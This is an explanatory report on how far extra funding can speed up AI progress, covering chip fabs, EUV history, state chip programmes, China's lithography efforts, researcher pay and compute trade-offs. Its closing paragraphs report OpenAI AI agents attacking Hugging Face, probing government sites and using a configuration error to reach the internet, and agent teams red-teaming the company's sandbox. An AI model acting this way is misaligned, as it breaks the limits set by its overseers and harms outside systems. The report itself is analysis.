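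A state can also stop construction within a day. In March, Patel had recommended Texas as a way for companies to avoid much of the red tape. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. ERCOT, which operates the grid, immediately stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more and suspended its first joint study of large new customers. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order threatened to delay about 300 large data centres. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that projects making all their own power might be exempt, which gave developers another reason to buy generators.

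On 21 September Abbott blocked much of that workaround by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. Some construction permits still went through until the agency shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

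The pause on grid connections lasted longer. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that it had ended. ERCOT was due to report on its audit by 10 December, and the state's utility commission planned to discuss the results on 17 December. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027. She has promised to halt data centre approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws. A federal programme could not easily overrule her on connections, because most of the Texas grid is outside the federal regulator's authority.

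## Paying for better chip technology

Factories, memory and power supplies determine how many AI chips companies can run, while better chip technology lets each chip do more. The same calculations then take fewer wafers and less electricity, which eases several shortages at once. But better technology is harder to buy than another fab. A chipmaker can build a fab by copying a process that already works, while researchers have to work out how to make something nobody has made before. More money pays for more attempts, but it cannot guarantee when one will succeed.

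### How much research Moore's law takes

For about fifty years, the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do the calculating) has doubled roughly every two years, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Engineers call this Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research the industry needed to keep it going. The paper adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divides the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result, called research effort, is the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

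Research effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level, but chips were improving only about as fast as in 1971. The industry had to double its effort about every ten years to keep that pace. The multiple falls to 8 if only the share of research that matches each company's chip patents is counted, and rises to 26 on the broadest definition. Intel's effort grew 347-fold, but Intel was a new company in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

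Bloom and colleagues describe this pattern with a simple model. If D is the number of transistors on a chip and S is research effort, then

growth rate of D = α × S ÷ D^β

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, because the yield of each researcher's work fell by about 7% a year while D grew by 35%. For the US economy as a whole, they put β at 3.4. Chip research has therefore become so much less productive mainly because the industry has pushed so far ahead, and it still responds to extra effort better than most research does.

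Suppose a state programme doubles research effort and keeps it at twice the level it would otherwise have reached each year. Chips at first improve at twice the usual rate. As they get better, further gains get harder, and growth sinks back towards 35%. According to the model, after t years the industry is ahead of its old schedule by

ln(2 − e^(−0.07t)) ÷ 0.07 years

or 3.7 years after five years and 5.8 years after ten. The lead never exceeds ten years, because effort would have doubled within ten years anyway.

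This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues also test a version in which they find only 1.7 times as many, partly because researchers repeat each other's work. The lead is then 2.8 years after five years and 4.7 years after ten. Bloom and colleagues expect such losses to be worst when research doubles within a single year, as a crash programme would attempt.

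The model also assumes that every idea reaches the factory immediately. If results take five years to reach production, a programme that started in 2027 would not produce better chips until 2032, and the industry would not be three or four years ahead of schedule until 2037. At the 30% yearly improvement that Berg and Ho assume for AI chips, a three-year lead means about 2.2 times as much computation per dollar. The industry spends on the order of $100 billion a year on research, so even the Apollo case would provide enough money to double that. The number of experienced chip engineers could not double as quickly, so some of the money would go into higher pay.

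Some economists dispute the premise that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that a doubling today adds far more transistors than a doubling in 1970, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. For AI, however, proportional gains are the right measure, since developers want each generation of chips to do several times as much as the last. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) quotes a study that raises another objection. In US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, the study found, research became more productive for the companies doing it, but rivals made the results obsolete sooner. If the same is true of chips, extra research might achieve more than Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, because AI companies benefit whichever chipmaker wins. But the study covers manufacturing in general, and the slow pace of Moore's law relative to research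 effort still needs an explanation.

### Why EUV took 33 years

EUV lithography is the best-documented case of chip research that eventually received almost all the money it could use. It began in Japan, where Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in 1986. When he presented the work at a physics meeting, the audience was highly sceptical. NTT preferred other kinds of lithography but let him continue with about five colleagues, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by SPIE, the international society for optics. By 1989 they could print lines half a micrometre wide, according to Kinoshita's own history of the technology (2005).

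American researchers met the same disbelief. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory went home from one conference vowing never to mention EUV again. A week later, William Brinkman of Bell Labs called him, and Brinkman later persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund the research. A larger budget would have helped in these early years, because only a handful of people were working on a problem that later occupied thousands. But older methods still worked, so chipmakers had little reason to pay for a replacement.

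That changed in the 1990s, when the industry saw that the older methods were nearing their limits. Intel's research director, John Carruthers, concluded that his company had to bet a billion dollars on EUV. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola set up a consortium, EUV LLC, which agreed to pay three national laboratories $250 million over three years. The payments covered the full cost of the laboratories' EUV research, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). Sandia Lab News, published by one of those laboratories, gives the project's cost as $300 million, perhaps because more companies joined later.

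The money let the researchers pursue six ways of making EUV light in parallel and compare results every six months. The method ASML now uses, firing a laser at tin, initially ranked last and became their favourite only after several rounds of tests. A project with less money might have dropped it early, so paying for parallel research was valuable here even though five of the six approaches lost.

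ASML started an EUV programme in 1997 and began working with the American consortium in 1999. In 2001 it assigned a small group with modest resources to build a prototype, which took until 2006. More engineers could probably have finished sooner. ASML shipped two prototypes that year, and one of them produced the first full-size EUV test chips in 2008. Samsung received a more advanced machine in 2010.

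By then the main difficulty was the light source. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the EUV light that hits it, so after a dozen mirrors only

0.7¹² ≈ 1.4%

of the light is left. ASML needed a source of about 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour, but the sources in its machines still delivered only about 11 watts in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. If speed rises in proportion to power, 11 watts is enough for five or six wafers an hour. Nobody could run a profitable fab at that speed.

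By 2012, development cost more than ASML could pay from its own revenue, according to Winston, who writes a supply-chain newsletter. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for its research. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which made the light source. Cymer had begun to hit each drop of tin with a weaker pulse before the main one, and the source's output reached about 40 watts that year. ASML did not introduce 250-watt sources in its commercial machines until 2018–19.

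Without the investment, ASML might have slowed down or stopped. But even with a rich owner and three of the world's largest chipmakers behind them, the engineers needed another five to six years to make the source bright and reliable enough. They could find solutions only by building a source, running it and seeing what failed. Chipmakers also had to adapt their masks, photoresists and design software to the new light, and each change affected the others. Jos Benschop, who had led ASML's EUV research from the start, once predicted volume production in 2006, but Samsung did not sell the first phones with EUV-made chips until 2019.

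As a rough guess, full funding from the beginning might have saved ten of the 33 years, mostly by starting the consortium earlier and giving ASML's prototype a larger team. This estimate doesn't account for the early researchers' reliance on advances in lasers, materials and plasma physics. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how universities, companies and government laboratories had made those advances over decades. An EUV programme with an unlimited budget in 1986 would have had to pay for some of them as well, or wait for them.

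### Larger masks by 2033

ASML and TSMC are planning a smaller step, from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, and it will still take seven years. With a 6-inch mask, a High-NA machine can print only half of the usual field at once, so the maker of a large AI processor has to join two exposures precisely. A 12-inch mask would remove this problem and let the machine process more wafers. TSMC (2026) and ASML announced in September that they aim to have a pilot line for such masks by 2031 and production-ready lithography systems by 2033. Until then, TSMC will use its High-NA machines with 6-inch masks.

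The plan takes so long because many suppliers have to change their equipment together. Neither company is short of money, and the plan does not depend on a discovery like the tin light source. But mask makers need larger blanks, new machines to write the patterns, and new instruments to inspect them, while ASML has to redesign the part of its machine that holds and moves the mask. Larger blanks also have more room for faults. A blank for today's EUV masks already costs about $100,000, largely because many turn out to be faulty, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

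A government could guarantee purchases to each of these suppliers so that none had to wait for the others to commit. It could also pay for two competing designs of the hardest parts. That might save a year or two, but the companies would still have to build the pilot line before they could learn from it.

Some problems are closer to physical limits. The molecules in photoresist, for instance, are now a noticeable fraction of the size of the lines. Harry Levinson, a lithography expert, told Semiconductor Engineering that he expects further improvement to be very hard. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore are trying a different type of laser for the EUV source, which they think could be five to ten times as efficient as the present one. A larger programme could pay for more projects of both kinds, as they cost little compared with a fab. If several succeeded, their benefits would mostly come in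 the 2030s.

### What governments have paid for

Some governments have supported chipmaking by buying chips, some by sharing the cost of research, and some by paying for factories. The sums in the table are rounded and not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Public money | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchases of early integrated circuits, 1962–68 | roughly $400 million | small, reliable computers for missiles and spacecraft | average price fell from about $50 to under $3 |
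| SEMATECH, 1988–96 | about $100 million a year | catching up with Japanese chip manufacturing | US industry recovered, but economists dispute the cause |
| US CHIPS Act, from 2022 | $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, plus tax credits | more chip production in the United States | new fabs, mostly with processes already in use elsewhere |
| Rapidus, from 2022 | about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion) promised by 2025 | making 2-nanometre chips in Japan | working test transistors in 2025, volume production planned for 2027 |
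| China's national chip funds, from 2014 | about ¥690 billion ($95 billion) | independence from foreign suppliers | advanced chips made without EUV, and an EUV prototype |

The US government got the most for its money when it bought early integrated circuits. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented these chips at their own expense at the end of the 1950s, while the armed forces funded rival ways of shrinking electronics that had little success. In 1962 the Air Force chose integrated circuits for the guidance computer of its Minuteman II missile, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose them for the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon. The government bought almost all American output that year. Its orders let manufacturers gain experience, and by 1968 nearly two thirds of sales went to other customers.

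The guarantee worked because the chips already existed and hardly anyone else would pay $50 for one. AI chips have plenty of private buyers, so a government would not repeat this success by ordering more of them. It would come closer by promising to buy the first products of an unproven technology, such as a new kind of memory or a brighter EUV source, at a price that covers the early losses.

SEMATECH was a research consortium funded equally by the US government and 14 American chip companies. American companies had been losing ground to Japanese ones but regained their lead in the early 1990s. The consortium may have helped by improving the machines its members used. But Japan's economy was slumping, South Korean companies were taking memory sales from Japanese ones, and Intel's processors were selling very well, so it is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed. The economists Douglas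 Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in the 1990s that SEMATECH's members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year because they could share results. That saved money, but it also means public funds partly replaced private research.

SEMATECH could not rescue American lithography. It supported GCA, once the leading maker of lithography machines, but chipmakers had already switched to Japanese suppliers and were reluctant to switch back. GCA's owner closed it in 1993. In 2001 ASML bought the last American lithography maker, Silicon Valley Group, for about $1.6 billion, according to Winston.

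The CHIPS Act pays companies to build in the United States, which is a different aim from speeding up the technology. TSMC's first Arizona fab started volume production in late 2024 with a 4-nanometre process that its Taiwanese fabs had used for years. The act's $39 billion for factories, spread over several years, is less than TSMC planned to invest in 2026 alone. The government also set aside $825 million for a research centre in Albany, New York, where companies can share EUV machines, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Such a centre can help smaller companies and suppliers test their ideas sooner, since few could afford their own EUV machine.

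Rapidus is a better test of whether money can create a new leading chipmaker, because it has had both funding and access to advanced technology. It began in 2022 with eight Japanese shareholders, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, and with technology from IBM, and it has been able to buy an EUV machine from ASML. Its test transistors in 2025 showed that its process could work, but not that it could make large chips in volume with a good yield, which takes even TSMC about a year. If Rapidus reaches volume production with a good yield in 2027, about five years after its founding, a state programme could reasonably expect to create another competitor by the early 2030s.

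### China's chips without ASML's best machines

China is the closest current test of very large public funding without access to the best suppliers. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and tightened its own controls on chip technology in 2022, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. China's three national funds (¥139 billion in 2014, ¥204 billion in 2019 and ¥344 billion in 2024) are part of its spending, and cities, state banks and companies such as Huawei add their own money.

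The strongest evidence of progress is in commercially available phones. Analysts who took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro in 2023 found a processor that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made with a 7-nanometre process and no EUV. Huawei's later Kirin 9030 processor came closer to the density of 5-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. Without EUV, SMIC prints each fine layer in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

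Each extra pass takes time and adds alignment errors. Lithography expert Chris Mack told Tom's Hardware that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper once a layer needs four. Designers can reduce the errors by leaving more space between the parts of a chip, but then fewer chips fit on a wafer. Public money is quite effective here because it can cover the cost of slow production and faulty chips. China has obtained usable processors this way, though fewer and worse ones than the same money would buy from TSMC.

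China is also starting to make its own DUV machines, though the extent of its success is disputed. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that production had begun and the machines were moving towards limited commercial use. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) summarises a report by The Information, in which two anonymous sources said that a state-backed company in Shanghai was due to deliver the first machines in 2026 to SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

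The forecast may still be right about scale. China aims to produce about five of these machines a year, against ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Ahn Jin-ho, who researches EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in October that he had not yet heard of an earlier Chinese DUV machine in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Regular chip output from the new machines at SMIC or CXMT would settle the question.

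Less is certain about China's EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, using parts from older ASML machines. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report. One source told Reuters that the team could not have built it without the knowledge of engineers China had recruited from ASML, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* notes that copying Zeiss's mirrors remains one of the hardest problems. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese ministries answered Reuters' questions. In October 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to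 *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

The latest public result is a light source from Langdao Silex, founded in 2024 by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous running, and 90% Chinese parts. Commercial machines need about 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Langdao showed its machine in Shanghai without switching it on, so nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. It may have measured the light where the tin emits it, whereas ASML measures the light that remains further along its path. In that case, the usable power would be well below 15 watts. Even if the 15-watt figure is accurate and comparable, it is close to what Cymer had in 2012. Cymer and ASML needed about six years to get from there to 125–150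 watts.

Some of China's EUV companies have much less money than you might expect from the size of the national funds. EUVIC Optics, which is also developing a light source, has just raised about $7 million from investors led by a Singaporean fund, according to iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). Its founder says chipmakers can already use the prototype to look for defects and develop photoresists. Companies in this position may make announcements partly to attract funding. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects are also under pressure to show results.

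Forecasts for a Chinese EUV machine differ by many years. The government wants its prototype to make working chips by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The experts cited by Jo doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within ten years. The forecasts differ partly because they describe different milestones, and a prototype that prints a working chip is still far from a machine that a fab can run all day. ASML got its first full-size test chips in 2008 and needed another eleven years to reach commercial products. China should need less time, since it knows which approach works and employs people who have built such machines before. But it has to replace Zeiss and many other suppliers that ASML could work with.

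Huawei is also trying to make denser chips without better lithography, by placing circuits closer together and shortening the paths that signals travel. It expects its chips to reach a density comparable to that of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Even if Huawei meets this target, the chips may still be expensive to make or use more power than TSMC's.

An American or European programme could buy from ASML's suppliers and hire openly instead of starting from salvaged parts, so it could probably create a second maker of EUV machines sooner than China can build its first. But ASML and the new maker would both need mirrors from Zeiss and people who know how to build these machines. Until there were more of each, the new maker could take specialists and parts that ASML needs to raise its own output.

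## What more money buys in AI research

A new chip process has to pass through many suppliers before it helps an AI company, but the company can use a better training method in its next model. Researchers find such methods by thinking of changes to the model or its data and using compute to test them. A larger budget could pay for more researchers and more compute. How much this would speed up the research depends on how many suitable people are available to hire and how well they can divide the work.

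### People, experiments and final runs

Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, account for a small part of spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went into final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

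For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the hours of chip time each released model would have needed, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The result depends on how efficiently the companies used their chips, which is uncertain. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and falls to about 12% without them. All these figures measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

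Anthropic's filing does not separate the cost of final runs from the cost of experiments. Tom's Hardware puts the combined cost of both, plus the company's own use of Claude, at about $3 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports another $1.71 billion in personnel costs in the latest quarter, though this includes sales and office staff.

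In 2024, OpenAI could have tripled its spending on final training runs by moving a billion dollars from the rest of its research compute, a cut of about a fifth. A laboratory can therefore afford a much larger final run without new funding, but it needs experiments to find out what to train. The giant state training run that Berg and Ho examined would increase spending on final runs, which are the smaller part of the research bill.

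A company behind the leaders can skip some experiments because it can see which ideas worked for others. It may learn from published papers and rumours, or train on a better model's answers. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A state project starting from nothing would be in a similar position, so its money would probably buy more progress while it was catching up than after it reached the frontier.

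### The duplication effect

Economists often describe research with a simple equation:

pace of progress = researchers^λ × D

D stands for how easy the remaining ideas are to find, and it shrinks as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.75, doubling them multiplies the pace by 2^0.75 ≈ 1.7, and if it is 0.5, by only 1.4. This shortfall is called the duplication effect, and it arises because researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work. As with chips, the higher pace would not last if the number of researchers then stayed the same.

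Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy adds almost nothing. Research speeds up only if people can divide it into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

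Trammell thinks that the usual equation is too optimistic about very large increases in the number of researchers. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many would make progress a hundred times as fast, with no upper limit. He gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers joined today, they could not double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test more ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work together.

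Trammell's main concern is the huge number of AI systems that may one day do research. He thinks that in the past, research was usually limited more by a shortage of people and equipment than by the difficulty of dividing the work. The equation is therefore probably still a reasonable guide if the number of human researchers doubles, but it might not be if the number grows fiftyfold. Nobody knows where the limit lies. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

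Rival companies also duplicate work because they keep their results secret. If one laboratory finds that an idea fails, the others may still pay to test it. A government that merged the laboratories could prevent some of this duplication, much as SEMATECH's members saved money by sharing results. But it might also lose some variety in how researchers think. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He is talking about identical copies of an AI system, but researchers who all follow one official plan could have a similar problem.

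### How much of the money goes into pay

Most research money pays for people, and the number of trained scientists rises slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared American scientists' wages with federal research spending. He found that when the government spent more, a significant part of the money went into higher wages, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others whose work was close to defence. He concluded that studies that ignored this might overstate the effect of public research money by 30–50%. Private companies also had to pay more for the same people, so government programmes discouraged some private research.

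AI laboratories are competing for an even smaller group. A recruiter quoted by 이 in *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world have the experience to build and release a leading model. Paying 2,000 people $10 million a year each would cost about $20 billion a year, or 8% of the Apollo-scale budget. But that would not create more people with this experience. Much of what they know comes from unpublished failures, such as data they threw away and experiments that brought no improvement.

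In 2025 Meta spent heavily to recruit AI talent. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead a new laboratory. It also hired the head of Apple's AI model team, reportedly for more than $200 million over several years. Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta said this was exaggerated, and Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, denied getting one. According to 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the offers were real and cheap compared with the value these people could create.

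Pay also rose for people below the very top. OpenAI's British company paid its 110 employees an average of $3.1 million in 2025, up from $1.47 million the year before, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). About two thirds of that was in shares, and the average includes sales and marketing staff. Share awards averaged $1.5 million across all of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. In China, the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept rose within a year from about 1 million to 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000), according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*.

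High pay did not always give a company more researchers. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to People in AI, which tracks the industry's staff. The departures may include layoffs, so they don't prove that Meta's pay offers failed. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and half of its researchers had been there for less than about ten months. Its total personnel costs rose even faster, to about 3.5 times their level a year earlier.

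One company can grow this fast by hiring from others, but the whole field cannot. The table estimates what would happen if all AI companies together doubled their spending on researchers' pay, using the same rule as for chips but with pay in place of price. The elasticities are assumptions, and the last two columns leave out any shortage of compute.

| Supply elasticity of researchers | Number of researchers | Average pay | Pace of progress if λ = 0.5 | Pace of progress if λ = 0.75 |
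|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.12 times | 1.78 times | 1.06 times | 1.09 times |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 1.12 times | 1.19 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 1.19 times | 1.30 times |
| 2 | 1.59 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times | 1.41 times |

For people who can already lead the training of a large model, the elasticity over one year is probably close to the lowest value. It should be higher for programmers and for scientists who could move from other fields. These newcomers would need time to learn, and experienced researchers would have to teach them.

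Hiring from a rival can still speed up progress because people take their knowledge with them. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped improve its models that work with images and video. The new employer can avoid experiments that failed elsewhere, and good methods spread through the industry. 华尔街见闻 also reports that only a few companies have enough chips to give anyone practice in very large training runs. A state programme could train more people by giving universities and smaller companies access to large clusters, although this would take chips from other research at first.

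A well-funded AI lab could also hire outside California. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, says that one Silicon Valley software engineer costs as much as three or four equally good ones in Europe, according to Xataka. Hiring there would help with ordinary engineering work, but less with the few jobs that require experience with the largest models.

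Laboratories may not want very large teams either. According to 이, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2025 that hundreds or thousands of people can improve Instagram at once, but that research on the most advanced AI needs the smallest group that can keep the whole system in their heads. He was explaining why he paid so much for so few people. If he is right, λ is low for the central decisions about a model, and extra staff would help more with well-defined tasks around it.

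### Can compute replace researchers?

If researchers are scarce, a programme could give the existing ones more chips so that they can try more ideas and spend less time choosing between them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but their estimate also matters to a government deciding what to buy.

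They measured it with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% compared with the price of compute. If companies respond by using σ% more compute for each researcher, then

ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

When σ is above 1, compute can replace people fairly well. When it is near 0, companies need compute and people in nearly fixed proportions, so adding one without the other helps little.

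Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and chip rents from Epoch AI. They took pay from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites. They had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training.

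The first estimate was 2.58, which means that compute can replace researchers very well. During those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee.

The second estimate allowed for the growing size of AI models. A method that improves a small model may not improve a large one, so researchers need some tests that are close in size to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of such tests a company could run, which depends on

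compute for research ÷ compute for training the largest models

If both amounts grow tenfold, the company can run no more tests than before, and each costs more. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that more researchers are useless without more large tests.

The estimates differ because one uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a large test, which rose faster than pay. In both calculations, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. With a falling price, this suggests that they were replacing people with compute, while with a rising price it suggests that they needed large tests and could not use people instead.

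Neither estimate is very reliable. Accounting for the size of the training runs completely changed the first result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the second estimate depends even more on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large tests each company could run, so the data contain no information about the effect of changing that number. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI are also far from one third, with other research using about nine times as much compute as final runs. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in what each source counts as training.

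Other evidence suggests that σ is not very low for raw compute. Since 2012, the compute available for experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers. If companies needed the two in fixed proportions, they would have much more compute than their staff could use, but they are still buying chips as fast as they can. This evidence is weaker for large tests, because their number has probably changed much less than total compute.

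A laboratory with all of OpenAI's computers, but with staff who worked ten times as slowly, would almost certainly make much slower progress, so the work of researchers must still matter when the number of large tests stays the same. A defender of the second estimate could reply that such a laboratory would have more compute than it could use, whereas today's researchers keep asking for more. But even slow researchers could use spare compute to run a program that searches automatically through many designs.

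The true value probably lies between the two estimates. Companies now pay very high prices for both researchers and chips, which they would have little reason to do if a shortage of one made the other almost worthless. Better ways of using small tests to predict how large models will perform would also let researchers do more with the same compute. An experiment would help more than further estimates from old accounts. A laboratory could give similar teams different amounts of compute for several months and compare their results, although some teams would work more slowly.

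### Raising both inputs

A large budget would not have to choose between people and compute. The equation that Whitfill and Wu use combines them into a single amount of research effort. If each input has the same weight, it is

effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where 1 stands for the present amount of each. The table compares their high estimate with the extreme case of σ = 0, in which the scarcer input sets the total.

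| Change | Effort if σ = 2.58 | Effort if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.47 times | no change |
| Twice the compute for experiments | 1.47 times | no change |
| Twice as much of both | 2 times | 2 times |

The disagreement about σ matters a great deal if only one input grows, but doesn't affect the result if both double. Doubling the effort would still multiply the pace of progress by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, or 1.7 if it is 0.75.

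Doubling the money would achieve less. If AI companies and the government together spent twice as much on researchers and on chips for experiments, they would get 12% more compute and 26% more researchers in the first year, assuming supply elasticities of 0.2 for chips and 0.5 for researchers. Research effort would then rise by 12–19%, depending on σ, and the pace of progress by about 6–14%, depending on both σ and λ. If both elasticities rose to 1 after five years, compute and researchers would each increase by 41%, and the pace of progress by 19–30%.

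These figures describe only how fast researchers improve their methods. The same budget would also pay for larger final runs, which make models more capable even if methods stay the same. But if researchers need large tests most, a laboratory that doubles both its research compute and its largest training run can run no more large tests than before, because the tests must grow with the final run. It would learn more about methods by letting final runs grow more slowly for a while.

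A single programme could do much better than these field-wide averages by taking chips from other uses, but it would still need enough researchers to use them well.

### Steps that have to wait

Even with plenty of people and chips, researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Suppose a team has to make three decisions about a model, each with five options, and every test takes a month. If the team settles one decision at a time, it needs 15 tests and three months. It could finish in one month by testing every combination, but that would take

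5 × 5 × 5 = 125 tests

or about eight times as much compute. For five decisions it would need 3,125 tests instead of 25. Good researchers would leave out many unpromising combinations, which would lower the cost. But they could only test options they had already thought of, and many useful ideas come from an unexpected result.

Training runs also have to proceed in sequence. Many chips can share the calculations for one adjustment of a model's internal numbers, but each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. Trammell therefore expects that more compute will let laboratories run more experiments at once, but that shortening each experiment will take better technology, such as faster chips.

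If steps that have to happen in order take up six months of a one-year project, doing everything else twice as fast shortens the project to nine months, and doing everything else ten times as fast shortens it to 6.6 months. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI development that has to happen in order, so the real saving could be larger or smaller.

Safety testing is one of these steps, because some dangerous behaviour appears only after a model becomes more capable. OpenAI stopped training its models twice within three months in 2026, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The first pause came after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success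 and failure at tasks, until 28 August. The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access.

The September pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's closed research systems. They found unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let them reach the internet. The company fixed these, restricted its network further and resumed training on 1 October.

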